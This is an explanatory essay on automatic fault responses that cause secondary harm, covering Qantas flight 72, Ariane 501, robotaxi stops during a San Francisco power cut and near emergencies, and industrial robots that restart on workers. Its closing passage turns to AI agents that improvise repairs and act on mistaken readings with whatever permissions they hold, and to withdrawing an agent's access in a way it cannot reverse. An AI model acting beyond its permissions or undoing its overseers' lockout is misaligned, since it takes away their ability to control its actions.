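The aircraft's other fault responses then repeated the mistake. Each computer had two channels that checked each other, and because they sampled the data at slightly different times, they calculated different positions for the elevators. The system treated the difference as a fault in the computer and transferred control to a second computer and then a third. But all three used the same algorithm and were still receiving data from unit 1. Two minutes and 41 seconds after the first pitch-down, another series of spikes caused a second, smaller pitch-down.

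### Who could have found the flaw

Airbus introduced the flaw while correcting a different one. The original design for the A330 and A340 used the A320's algorithm, which had no 1.2-second hold. During a test flight in December 1991, the two sensors on one side of an A340 temporarily gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected the correct sensor on the other side. Airbus redesigned the algorithm to prevent this. According to the ATSB, the spikes on flight 72 would not have significantly affected the original version.

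Airbus's safety assessment did cover the relevant outcome, a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, and classed it as hazardous. But Airbus identified only one possible cause, two units giving similar wrong values at the same time, and concluded that no failure in a single unit could have this effect. The company knew that spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight. The supplier's analysis of how its unit could fail did not include repeated spikes.

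Airbus's engineers had the best chance of finding the problem. Their simulator let them feed in chosen sensor values, and a test of two spikes at varying intervals would probably have exposed it. But they would have needed a reason to choose that test from an enormous number of possible ones. The European regulator told the ATSB that certifiers would not normally have looked closely at such a change.

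In September 2006, the same unit on the same aircraft had sent spikes for about half an hour, causing false stall warnings but no reported change in the flight path. Airbus did not know about this event before the accident. A report would have shown that one unit could send many spikes on a single flight, but it would not by itself have revealed the danger of the 1.2-second interval.

The flaw caused pitch-downs rarely enough to meet the certification rules. A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours with one known pitch-down of this kind, or about 3.6 per 100 million hours. The guidance for hazardous failures allowed up to ten per 100 million hours. The observed rate was about 36 times Airbus's own target of fewer than one per billion hours. A single event gives only a rough estimate, but it shows that a calculated probability can be far from the real one when the analysis leaves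 out a cause.

After the accident, Airbus gave crews a procedure for dealing with a unit that was sending spikes, and then redesigned the algorithm. The ATSB judged that the redesign would prevent the same type of accident. Airbus also checked how the computers handled other measurements and found some lesser weaknesses, all in situations where one of the three units was already unavailable. The units' supplier modified them to detect this kind of data fault better. Unlike the response to flight 751, these corrections changed the automatic system as well as the instructions to pilots.

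### Ariane 501 and the identical backup

On flight 72, the backup computers shared the flaw of the computer they replaced. The same weakness destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (1996) describes a standard design in which an inertial reference system measured the rocket's orientation and movement and sent the results to the computer that flew it. The rocket carried two of these systems, with identical software taken from the earlier Ariane 4.

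About 30 seconds after Ariane 5 lifted off, software in its two guidance units tried to store a number in a format too small to hold it, which caused an error known as an exception. According to BTW Media, the specified response was to shut down the unit's processor, and both units did so almost together. The failed calculation was part of a function that aligned the units before launch and was not needed after lift-off. ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) attributes the loss of the rocket to the complete loss of guidance and attitude information caused by the shutdowns.

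The design implicitly assumed that an exception would come from a random hardware fault, in which case shutting down the unit makes sense because the other unit is probably healthy. This assumption fails for a software error, because identical units given the same input will produce the same error. The shutdown did more harm than the error itself, which was in a calculation the rocket no longer needed. Had the units ignored the error and continued to send their other data, the guidance system would probably have kept working.

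The people who specified the units could have found the problem by checking Ariane 5's planned trajectory, which produced larger values than Ariane 4's. But the specification left out the trajectory data, and the most realistic system tests simulated the units' output instead of using the real units. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, disagreed with the inquiry's emphasis on software errors and argued that the real failure was in establishing what the new rocket and its environment required. In both accounts, the software faced conditions that its original designers had no reason to expect.

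ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* called for switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, testing the complete system with realistic inputs and as much real equipment as possible, and never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best available data. Furniss put the cost of the new measures at up to $320 million.

The recommendation that sensors keep sending data suits Ariane 501 but would be risky as a general rule. On flight 72, the faulty unit kept sending data, and the harm came from a computer that treated the data as valid. Continuing to send is safer if the unit also marks doubtful data and the receiving computer can work without it. Otherwise, the recommendation depends on the unstated assumption that poor data is better than none.

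### How often the assumption is right

Accident reports give a one-sided view of these systems, because investigators rarely write at length about faults that an automatic response handled well. The successes of automatic ground collision avoidance, however, are easy to recognise. The system, fitted to US F-16 fighters since 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The US Air Force has credited it with saving several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness and would almost certainly have died otherwise.

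The A330's filter also worked far more often than it failed. During flight 72, unit 1 sent many angle-of-attack spikes, and the computers rejected almost all of them. The half-hour of spikes in 2006 had no reported effect on the flight path. An aircraft without a filter would have been exposed to every false value, so the harm on flight 72 is a reason to improve the filter rather than remove it.

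A rule does more good than harm when qB is greater than (1 − q)L, where q is the fraction of activations in which its assumption is correct, B is the harm the response prevents when the assumption is correct, and L is the harm it causes when the assumption is wrong. Stall protection can meet this condition even if many of its activations are false, because a real stall could kill everyone on board, while the false activation on flight 72 injured many people but killed nobody.

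Automatic thrust restoration (ATR) can be justified for one airline but not another. An airline that cut thrust sharply after takeoff had good reason to want it, because losing an engine at that point could make the aircraft descend. SAS did not use that procedure, and its aircraft had another function to increase thrust after an engine failure, so ATR offered it much less benefit for the same risk. This supports the Swedish recommendation to let airlines like SAS switch ATR off.

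Designers can also reduce L, the harm done when the assumption is wrong, without knowing how it will be wrong. Airbus limited how far the protective functions could move the elevators. After the second pitch-down on flight 72 began, the computers' fault checks disabled one of the two functions, which reduced the maximum movement from 10° to 6°. Near the ground, where a false command would be most dangerous, neither function could realistically have responded to these spikes. One did not operate at landing speeds, and below 500 feet the other acted only after the high reading had lasted two seconds, by which time the computers would already have rejected the faulty unit.

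## When stopping a vehicle is not safe

An aircraft with a fault has to keep flying, but an automated car that can no longer drive properly can usually stop. A car stopped on a wide shoulder is in almost nobody's way, but one stopped in the middle of a junction can block an ambulance.

### What the minimal risk condition promises

The term "minimal risk condition" comes from J3016, which also defines the levels of driving automation. The engineering association SAE International (2021) publishes J3016 and revised it with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard for the manoeuvres that stop an automated car, uses the same definition: a "stable, stopped condition" that a person or the driving system may bring about "in order to reduce the risk of a crash" when a trip cannot or should not continue.

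The stop is meant only to reduce the risk of a crash, so, as Koopman warned, it need not be the safest one available. The definition does not cover other risks, such as the stationary car blocking a fire engine.

In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith objected that the definition sets no minimum standard. J3016 allows the condition to vary with the type and extent of the system's own failure, so a poorly designed system has an easier target than a good one. Smith proposed separating the attainable condition, the best state the car can reach given its faults, from the expected condition, the state a working driving system could reach in the same car on the same road.

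If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, and stopping in the lane satisfies both definitions. If the car instead hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. But the car is still expected to stop on the shoulder, so Smith counts the stop in the lane as a failure of the driving system, though not necessarily a blameworthy one.

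Without a minimum standard, Levels 3 and 4 of automation also become harder to tell apart. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over, while at Level 4 the system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If any stop counts as one, a car that halts in its lane when its driver fails to respond qualifies as Level 4. Smith concedes that the proposal makes it necessary to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the car begins, which is difficult because a part such as a brake actuator could belong to either.

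### What each response assumes

An automated car with a fault has roughly three options: stop in its lane, pull over, or carry on with reduced capability, for example by driving slowly to a depot. Each is reasonable only in certain surroundings.

| Response | What it assumes | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Other drivers will see the car and can stop or go round it, and nobody urgently needs the lane | Fast traffic comes round a bend, or a fire engine needs a narrow street |
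| Pull over | The way to the roadside is clear, and the car could detect anyone in it | Someone is lying beside or under the car, as in the Cruise crash |
| Carry on with reduced capability | The parts that still work are good enough for the road ahead, and the fault will not get worse | The car has damage it has not detected, or the traffic becomes harder to handle |

The right choice therefore depends on the fault and the road. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. Road builders can also make the choice easier. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues study how to design refuges where automated vehicles can stop away from traffic.

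The ISO standard describes the stopping manoeuvre as a last resort, for use only when the system cannot continue driving. The manoeuvre is meant to achieve the safest possible stop rather than the quickest, and it may break traffic rules to do so. But the standard does not cover the decision to begin the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the situations that could require one. A developer who adopts the rule "stop when in doubt" must therefore decide how much doubt justifies stopping.

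The standard's definition of a fallback also excludes temporary stops if the car is still within the conditions it was designed for. A car that pauses at a junction to wait for advice may never formally enter a minimal risk condition, although the driver behind it cannot tell the two kinds of stop apart.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped mid-ride. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) described videos of several cars standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

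According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a junction with dark traffic signals as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm its choice before it proceeds. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and these requests spiked. Staff fell behind, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

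Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution early in its deployment, and it worked in smaller power cuts. When a single car needs confirmation at one junction, the result is a short wait. The step relied on an unstated assumption that requests would arrive more or less independently, so that someone would usually be free to answer. As a hypothetical example, if staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 50 arrive, few cars wait long. If 90 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 30 every minute, so after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. The power cut led cars across the fleet to request confirmation for the same reason at once, much as one oversized number shut down both of Ariane 5's guidance units.

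Lost communications may have contributed. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot receive an answer, no matter how many staff are on duty. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith considered this and two other possible explanations, that the cars rejected the advice they received and that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account best fits the last explanation, although a staff shortage alone would also produce a backlog.

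Smith also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Answering requests in the order they arrive can then waste time, because a car with permission to move may be stuck behind one without it. Staff would need to treat the cars as a single traffic jam and free them in the right order.

If the dark signals are the initial failure and the pause for confirmation is the recovery action, the natural alternative is to proceed as at a four-way stop. The cars were capable of that, and for those that waited longest it would probably have caused less disruption. But police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, where a car following the four-way-stop rule could have driven against an officer's signals. The confirmations mostly added delay if remote staff almost never told a car not to go, but if staff often did, removing the confirmations could reduce traffic jams but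 cause collisions. Waymo's account gives no figure for how often this happened.

During the power cut, Waymo paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. It later chose to reduce the number of requests by sending its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions with no working traffic lights "more decisively". The update should help in future power cuts, but a different citywide problem could still overwhelm the staff with requests, so what a car does while it waits also matters. Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably only Level 3, regardless of how its maker classifies it.

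Mass stoppages have also affected operators other than Waymo. More than 100 robotaxis came to a standstill in the Chinese city of Wuhan, according to Bensley in *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*. The official explanation was a "system failure", which leaves open whether the cars stopped because of the fault or because of their response to it. A fleet that stopped like this during an earthquake, flood or fire could obstruct emergency services across a city.

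### The robotaxi near the Dallas explosion

On 28 May 2026, a gas explosion at an apartment building in Dallas killed three people. Jonathan Banda, a deputy constable, found an empty Waymo car standing sideways in a street that fire engines needed. KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026) describes his body camera footage. Banda told the car to go forward and reached in to grab the steering wheel. When a remote assistant came on the line, Banda asked the assistant to move the car at once. More than 30 seconds later, the assistant said the system seemed to be having a problem, then asked for Banda's agency and badge number before letting him drive. The whole exchange took about three and a half minutes.

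News reports have treated the stop as a failure of the car's software, but Waymo says the car was partway through a three-point turn and was giving way to other traffic when Banda approached. If so, the stop was ordinary driving rather than a fallback or recovery action, and any delay it caused was not secondary harm. However, FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* quotes the assistant as saying that the system "seems to be having a minor issue", which suggests that something besides giving way kept the car there. The car may have begun by giving way and then been unable to resume. Neither version establishes that it stopped because it had detected a fault.

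The car certainly occupied a deputy during an emergency, but it is also uncertain whether it delayed a fire engine, and by how much. Bensley writes that the car held up rescuers for over three minutes, but that is roughly how long Banda spent trying to move it. The car did not keep the first fire crew away, because that crew had reached the building within two minutes of the report of a gas leak and was about to go in when it exploded. Waymo maintains that the street remained clear and that other vehicles passed unimpeded. Banda says in a law firm's press release on Business Wire that the car was blocking "over half of the road". He told FOX 4 that another engine was coming down the street with hoses when the assistant released the car to him.

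Requesting a badge number helps prevent people from stealing cars by posing as police officers. In this case, however, the assistant was talking to an officer beside a major fire, and the check lengthened an existing delay.

The effect was clearer in a similar event in Austin on 1 March 2026, when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. Waymo and emergency officials confirmed this to Axios (*Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). The car had frozen during a U-turn, according to Bensley, and a police officer had to get in and move it. A car that stops partway through a turn blocks far more of the road than it would in its lane, so finishing the turn or backing out may well be safer than waiting.

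### What the US regulator has asked for

In a letter to developers dated 8 July, NHTSA (2026) said it had found a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke or traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", the term Cruise's chief executive had used for the 2023 crash. It also pointed out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews can be fined or even jailed.

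The letter applies a broader test than J3016. A stationary car with almost no risk of being hit could satisfy J3016 and still be unacceptable to NHTSA if it blocked an ambulance. However, *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) notes that the letter is not a binding rule. It names no company and sets no performance standard. NHTSA asked developers to present their solutions at meetings that month and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that failed to act.

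On 30 July, NHTSA announced the first update of its federal guidance on automated vehicles since 2017. Fischer lists post-crash protocols, remote assistance and dealings with emergency crews among its subjects. The update could give more specific advice on when a car may move again after hitting something, a question the Cruise crash raised. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency also began work in March on performance requirements, which would be binding. Those must be objective enough to test, and it is hard to write an objective test for whether a car has stopped in a sensible place.

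A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would go further by requiring companies to run an emergency hotline that responds within 30 seconds, and to comply within two minutes when officials order their vehicles to avoid an area. The hotline would address only part of what went wrong in Dallas, because much of the delay there came after the remote assistant had answered. A limit on how long a car may take to get out of the way would better meet fire crews' needs.

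### The UN rules and a gap in reporting

On 24 June 2026, a UN vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The United States voted in favour. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, while *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a post by Foretellix, which sells testing software, gives January 2027 for Regulation 185.

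The rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a list of late amendments from the UN commission responsible for the forum, replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate, but Smith, who had spent four years pressing for a minimum standard for the condition, called the expected change unfortunate. The more modest term does not set such a standard, and it may make a poor stopping place easier to defend.

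UN News reports a general requirement in the rules that a driving system perform at least as well as a competent human driver and obey traffic law. After a collision, the meaning is fairly clear, because a competent driver stops and finds out what happened. Exponent judged the Cruise taxi's pull-over by much the same standard.

For fallbacks, the rules depend more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service than on tests with a pass mark, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Annex 3 of Regulation 185 lists the events a manufacturer must report, including a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary.

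That item covers less than it seems to. SAE International's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft dated 26 April, said that the text did not require a report when a car reached the condition but stopped in an unsafe place, or when it came into conflict with other road users on the way to a successful stop. On that reading, a pull-over like Cruise's would count as a successful fallback. The injuries it caused would presumably be reportable as a crash, but a car that stopped across a fire engine's route without touching anyone might not be reported at all.

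The final text does not seem to have closed this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, the adopted regulation is the draft circulated in April plus later modifications. UNECE's paragraph-by-paragraph list of the May amendments does not include Annex 3. Its summary of the final changes mentions the fallback requirements and data recording, but no change to what manufacturers must report.

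SAE had a fair point about the wording, because the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place, and manufacturers cannot consistently report something undefined. SAE International's companion proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), suggested that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that. But nobody can work out how often unsafe stops happen without counting them. A rule could avoid the problem of definition, for instance by requiring a report whenever an automated car stays stopped in a traffic lane for more than a minute when traffic does not require it. The drafters will have chances to add such a rule, since GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for at least two more rounds of amendments.

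Recording raises a similar but smaller problem. In May, UNECE published a proposal for the global regulation that would require camera images to cover the seven seconds before and after an event. A recording timed from the Cruise taxi's impact with the pedestrian would have ended while the car was still dragging her.

### Braking after a crash

Doing nothing after a collision can also be dangerous. The first impact can leave the driver stunned or unconscious while the car rolls towards oncoming traffic or a crowded pavement. Post-collision braking is a scripted recovery for this situation. When the crash sensors detect an impact, the car brakes without waiting for the driver, to prevent a second impact or make it less severe.

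There is a strong physical case for braking after a first collision. A car moving at speed v with a constant deceleration a travels v²/2a before it stops. If a car leaves the collision at 30 mph and coasts, losing speed at a plausible 0.05 g, it rolls for about 600 feet. If the brakes slow it at 0.5 g, it stops in about 60 feet. Even when the second impact is too close to avoid, braking reduces the energy of that impact. A car that hits a wall at 15 mph has a quarter of the energy to absorb that it would have at 30 mph.

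This calculation shows what working brakes can do, but not how many injuries they prevent on real roads. Measuring that would require comparing crashes of similar cars with and without the feature, and accounting for cases in which the driver braked anyway or the first impact disabled the brakes.

Automated cars need an equivalent, since the collision may also disable the software that drives them. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) calls the last resort a "failure mitigation strategy", in which the vehicle itself makes a controlled stop along its path when its driving system is too badly damaged to perform a fallback. J3016 also treats crash mitigation as part of a working system's job. Under the ISO standard, collision avoidance stays active while the car performs a stopping manoeuvre.

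Braking after a crash needs much less information than pulling over. It is usually right regardless of whether the impact was at the front or the side, or whether the car hit a person or a traffic cone. If someone is under the car, pulling over drags them farther than braking would.

Braking stops a car from running into others, but it can cause secondary harm by leaving the car on a railway crossing or in a fast lane, where others may run into it. To reduce the risk of a collision in the lane, designers can make the car switch on its hazard lights and call for help at once. To reduce the risk of being stranded on a crossing, they can let a driver who is still in control cancel the braking with the accelerator. A driverless car doesn't have this option, so before it leaves a dangerous spot, its software or a remote operator has to establish that nobody is in its path or underneath it.

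## Industrial robots that trap people or restart

A stationary factory robot is usually harmless, unlike a stationary car with traffic moving around it, and most of the danger comes when the robot moves again. An industrial robot is a motor-driven arm that typically works inside a fenced area called a cell, where it welds, lifts or assembles parts. People stay outside while it runs, but someone often has to go in when it stops with a fault. That person's safety then depends on who or what decides that the fault is over.

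### From fault to restart

An interruption should go through five steps:

1. Something goes wrong, for example when a sensor fails to register a part, and the robot stops working.
2. A worker opens a gate in the fence. A switch on the gate triggers a protective stop, which keeps the robot still while the gate is open.
3. The worker goes in and clears the fault.
4. The worker leaves, closes the gate and presses a reset button.
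5. Someone gives a separate start command, and the robot resumes its programme.

The robot can resume too early if the protective stop in step 2 never happens. A robot that cannot find a part may be waiting for a signal with its motors still on. To a worker, it looks the same as a robot that cannot move. If the worker gets in without triggering the gate switch and frees the part, the sensor detects it and the programme resumes at once. Under machine-safety standards, a start in an automatic machine's normal sequence can still count as unexpected for the person working on it.

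ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, requires the reset and the start to be separate. The reset must be a deliberate act, and it must not start the machine, only allow it to accept a start command. The reset button must be outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside. If part of the zone is out of sight, the designer needs a special procedure. One option is for the last person out to press a button inside the zone, after which someone must press a second button outside within a set time.

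A view into the enclosure matters because a gate switch detects only whether the gate is open. On 2 December 2024, an 18-year-old worker entered a robot's enclosure to clean a sensor, according to SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a post on a workplace safety site. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot as intended, but a co-worker who didn't know he was inside reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him. The death falls outside the definition of secondary harm because a person decided to reset the machine, but a reset button inside the enclosure might have prevented it.

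Light curtains, which stop a machine when something interrupts their beams, can have the same blind spot. In April 2013, Reco Allen was leaning into a metal press at a car-parts factory in Alabama when the operator, who had not noticed him, started it. The vertical curtain did not detect Allen because he was so slight. Bloomberg Businessweek's *Inside Alabama's Auto Jobs Boom* reports that the plant's general manager had earlier proposed covering the gap with horizontal beams for $6,000 to $7,000. A vice-president rejected the idea and told him to install a $150 safety bar instead.

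Some robots may restart without anyone pressing a button. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, requires a manual reset after an emergency stop but lets some protective stops end automatically. Where people and robots share a workspace, the robot can stand still under power while someone is close and resume when that person leaves. The 2025 edition's term for this is "monitored standstill". It saves a lot of time, but it assumes that a person the sensors no longer detect has left. The Cruise and Zoox robotaxis moved when that assumption was false.

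Power cuts create a similar risk. If a machine stops because the electricity fails, it must not restart merely because the supply returns. ISO 14118, the standard on unexpected start-up, therefore relies first on isolation, which means disconnecting the machine from its energy supplies and releasing any energy stored in it.

### The death of Regina Elsea

On 18 June 2016, an assembly line stopped at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama. Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old temporary worker, and three colleagues entered a robot's cell to clear a sensor fault. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Alabama auto parts supplier to Kia and Hyundai, staffing agencies face $2.5M* (2016) states that the robot "restarted abruptly" and crushed her. She died the next day.

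Bloomberg Businessweek adds that a computer had displayed "Stud Fault" for Robot 23, where bolts often got stuck. The team called maintenance and waited several minutes, but nobody came. The workers had a quota of 420 dashboard frames per shift and seldom made more than 350. Elsea then entered the robot's cell with a tool that looks like a screwdriver on the factory's video. In this account she entered alone, but both government departments that described the accident say several people were in the cell.

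The official statements establish that the machinery still had power and started while she was working on the fault, but they do not identify the signal that started it. The magazine's wording, "Whatever she did to Robot 23, it surged back to life", suggests that clearing the fault triggered the restart. If so, the robot's own controls registered the fault as over and restarted it, and her death was secondary harm that requiring a separate start command would have avoided. But a control failure or another person's action could also have started the robot.

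Lockout would have protected her in any of these cases, because a disconnected motor cannot respond to any signal. In lockout, the worker shuts the machine down, disconnects its energy supply and fixes a personal padlock to the switch. They then release stored energy, such as compressed air, and check that the machine will not start. When several people go in, each adds a lock, so the machine cannot be restarted until everyone at risk has come out and removed their own.

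The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the part of the Labor Department that enforces workplace safety law, cited Ajin, alleging that the company had not used its energy-control procedures, had let workers enter without shutting the machinery down or securing stored energy, and had not provided locks. Ajin had written procedures, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* describes workers entering cells without lockout at least five times in the 15 minutes before the accident, in front of supervisors who did nothing. Supervisors themselves entered without lockout on two other occasions.

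Ajin pleaded guilty to a willful safety violation, and in 2020 a federal court fined it $500,000 and ordered it to pay $1 million to Elsea's estate. In 2023, a judge upheld more than $1 million of the separate civil penalties, but OSHRC, the commission that hears disputes over OSHA's citations, still listed the case as awaiting review in its *Commissioners’ Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on June 30, 2026* (2026). According to OSHRC's *Briefing Notice*, the questions include whether some of the violations were willful and whether the judge should have relied on the guilty plea.

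Frequent faults make lockout harder to enforce, since each one tempts workers to skip it and save a few minutes. The robot's design can add to the temptation. OSHA's *Case Study 2* describes a robot that loses its computer memory whenever someone switches it off. OSHA says the employer must still protect its workers, and could rewire the robot to keep the memory. In the General Motors case that OSHA cites with this example, a federal appeals court read the law more narrowly, holding in 1996 that the lockout rule covers only start-ups that come without warning, and that the company's machines gave enough warning. Even on that reading, the rule would cover an abrupt restart like Robot 23's.

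### Pinned by a robot that has stopped

A co-worker hit the line's emergency stop, but it did not free Elsea. She remained conscious, pinned against a steel frame with two welding tips in her upper body. Nobody knew how to make the robot release her. The team leader fetched a technician from another part of the plant, who did not know either. She was still trapped when emergency crews arrived several minutes later and locked out the power. It is not clear whether a quicker release would have saved her.

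A robot arm usually has spring-loaded brakes in its joints that engage when the power goes off. The brakes stop a heavy arm from falling, but they also keep it pressed against anyone it has caught. The electrical standard for machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, which affect a trapped person differently.

| Stop category | What the robot does | Effect on a trapped person |
|---|---|---|
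| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once, and the brakes close | The motors stop pushing, but the arm stays where it is and cannot back away |
| 1 | Slows down under control, then cuts the power | The result is the same, and the arm may press further in while it slows |
| 2 | Slows down under control and keeps the power on | The arm can back away on command, but a wrong command or a control fault could drive it further in |

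ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, allows only stop categories 0 and 1, which both end with the power cut. This is sensible when the control system may be faulty, because without power the software cannot drive the arm. But it also removes the easiest way to lift the arm off someone. Protective stops can use category 2, which leaves the power on, provided that a safety function checks that the arm stays still and cuts the power if it moves.

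Backing away can matter because a robot arm that stops against a person can keep pressing on them with its joints locked. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work beside people, models the chest as a spring with a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre. The force on it is F = kx, where k is the stiffness and x is the distance the arm has pressed in. An arm that stops 10 mm after touching the chest presses with 250 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25 kg load. Moving back 10 mm removes that force. The specification limits the force for clamping the chest to 140 newtons but allows twice that in a brief contact from which the person can recoil. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates this guidance. The spring model suits light contact, but it is of little use for understanding injuries like Elsea's.

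Stopping automatically after a collision plainly does less harm than continuing to push. It may do more harm than stopping and then reversing a short distance, which some robots already do to relieve the force. Reversing works only if the way back is clear and the movement releases the person. At Ajin, it could have torn Elsea's wounds or struck one of the others in the cell. A short automatic retreat therefore seems reasonable for a light robot that has bumped into someone, but in a severe entrapment, a person needs to judge which way the arm should move.

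Freeing a person trapped by a robot requires some way to move the arm. ISO 13850 forbids an emergency stop from interfering with equipment for releasing trapped people. The general machine-safety standard, ISO 12100, suggests providing ways to reverse parts or to move them by hand after an emergency stop. ISO 10218 requires a way to move a robot's joints without drive power in an emergency. A common method is a button that releases one joint's brake. A joint that carries weight can drop as soon as its brake opens, so the instructions must warn of this risk, and rescuers may first have to support the arm with a hoist or a forklift.

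This equipment helps only if the people nearby can use it. A factory needs someone on every shift who has practised freeing a person from that particular machine. Allen's arms were in the heated press for about an hour, while someone cooled him with a fan, before emergency crews got him out.

### Faults and maintenance in the injury records

The best breakdown by task comes from South Korea. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43 percent, and installation or preparation for 11 percent. The other 46 percent happened during operation, but Lee and colleagues explain that these involved abnormal jobs, such as removing debris without stopping the robot properly, so the share during undisturbed running is probably well below 46 percent.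 In just over half of the 369 accidents, the robot caught or crushed part of the person's body.

Lee and colleagues classify the direct cause of 237 accidents as unsafe behaviour, which includes entering dangerous places. This category describes what the injured person did but can obscure why. Elsea's entry into the cell would fit, even though her supervisors routinely allowed such entries and OSHA found that she had no lock to use.

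*Robot-Related Fatalities at Work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) identified 41 deaths. In 78 percent of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, and many of these accidents happened during maintenance on a robot. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists 20 accidents between January 2019 and February 2024 that match the word "robot". Eight were fatal, excluding a death from natural causes, but a match does not prove that a robot caused the death.

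These figures do not give the risk per hour, because nobody counted how long people spent on each task. If, for example, maintenance took up 5 percent of a robot's time and caused 43 percent of the injuries, the hourly rate during maintenance would be (0.43 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.57 ÷ 0.95), or about 14 times the rate for the rest of the time. Much of the difference would come from people being within the robot's reach, since a fence keeps them away in normal running. The records also don't separate automatic restarts from those that a co-worker caused, so they cannot show how much of the harm was secondary.

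The largest set of claims, reported in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), is less helpful on this point. It contains 1,076 claims, 85 percent of them minor enough to involve no more than a week off work. The yearly number fell by 51 percent over the period. The reviewers classified about three-quarters of the claims as involving arms in collaborative applications, in a workspace shared with people. That share is surprisingly high for a period that began before robots designed for such work were common. The reviewers had only one to three sentences about each injury, and they counted uses such as welding and material handling as collaborative, although conventional robots also perform them.

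### Machines without a fence

Many of the reset rules depend on a fixed danger zone. A mobile warehouse robot's danger zone moves with it, so there is no gate to close and no single place to check that everyone is clear. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders and colleagues, 2024) found 77 severe robot accidents in US reports from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of them, mainly breaking people's legs and feet. Suresh and colleagues describe an Ohio case in which a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch and a wheel rolled over his hand.

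A mobile robot often relies on its own sensors to decide that the way is clear. That is acceptable after a pedestrian has walked past in front of it, but much less so when someone may be underneath. After a collision or a fault, the robot can still follow the rule that a reset must not cause movement, and wait for a separate command from someone who has checked that no one is under it or in its way. Lockout also works without a fence if workers can reach the switch without putting a hand near the wheels. Like a robot arm that has trapped someone, a mobile robot that has stopped on someone's foot needs a way to be moved without its motors.

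An AI agent has no visible danger zone. It can affect anything its passwords and permissions reach, and nobody can look across a company's databases to check that no colleague is halfway through a repair. The closest equivalent to lockout is for an engineer to withdraw the agent's access before starting work, in a way the agent cannot reverse. Telling the agent to wait until the fault is over is much weaker, because the agent must then judge when that is, just as a waiting robot relies on a sensor.

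Cutting an agent's access immediately can leave people stuck, as a category 0 stop can. If the agent was halfway through moving customer records, some customers may be unable to use their accounts until somebody finishes or reverses the move. Engineers need a way to do that without the agent, and need to have practised it.

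## AI agents that try to repair their own errors

Engineers can decide in advance when a factory robot may move again after a failure, but an AI agent that improvises its recovery has no such rule to follow. It can misread the situation and act on the mistake within seconds, using any permission it has.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

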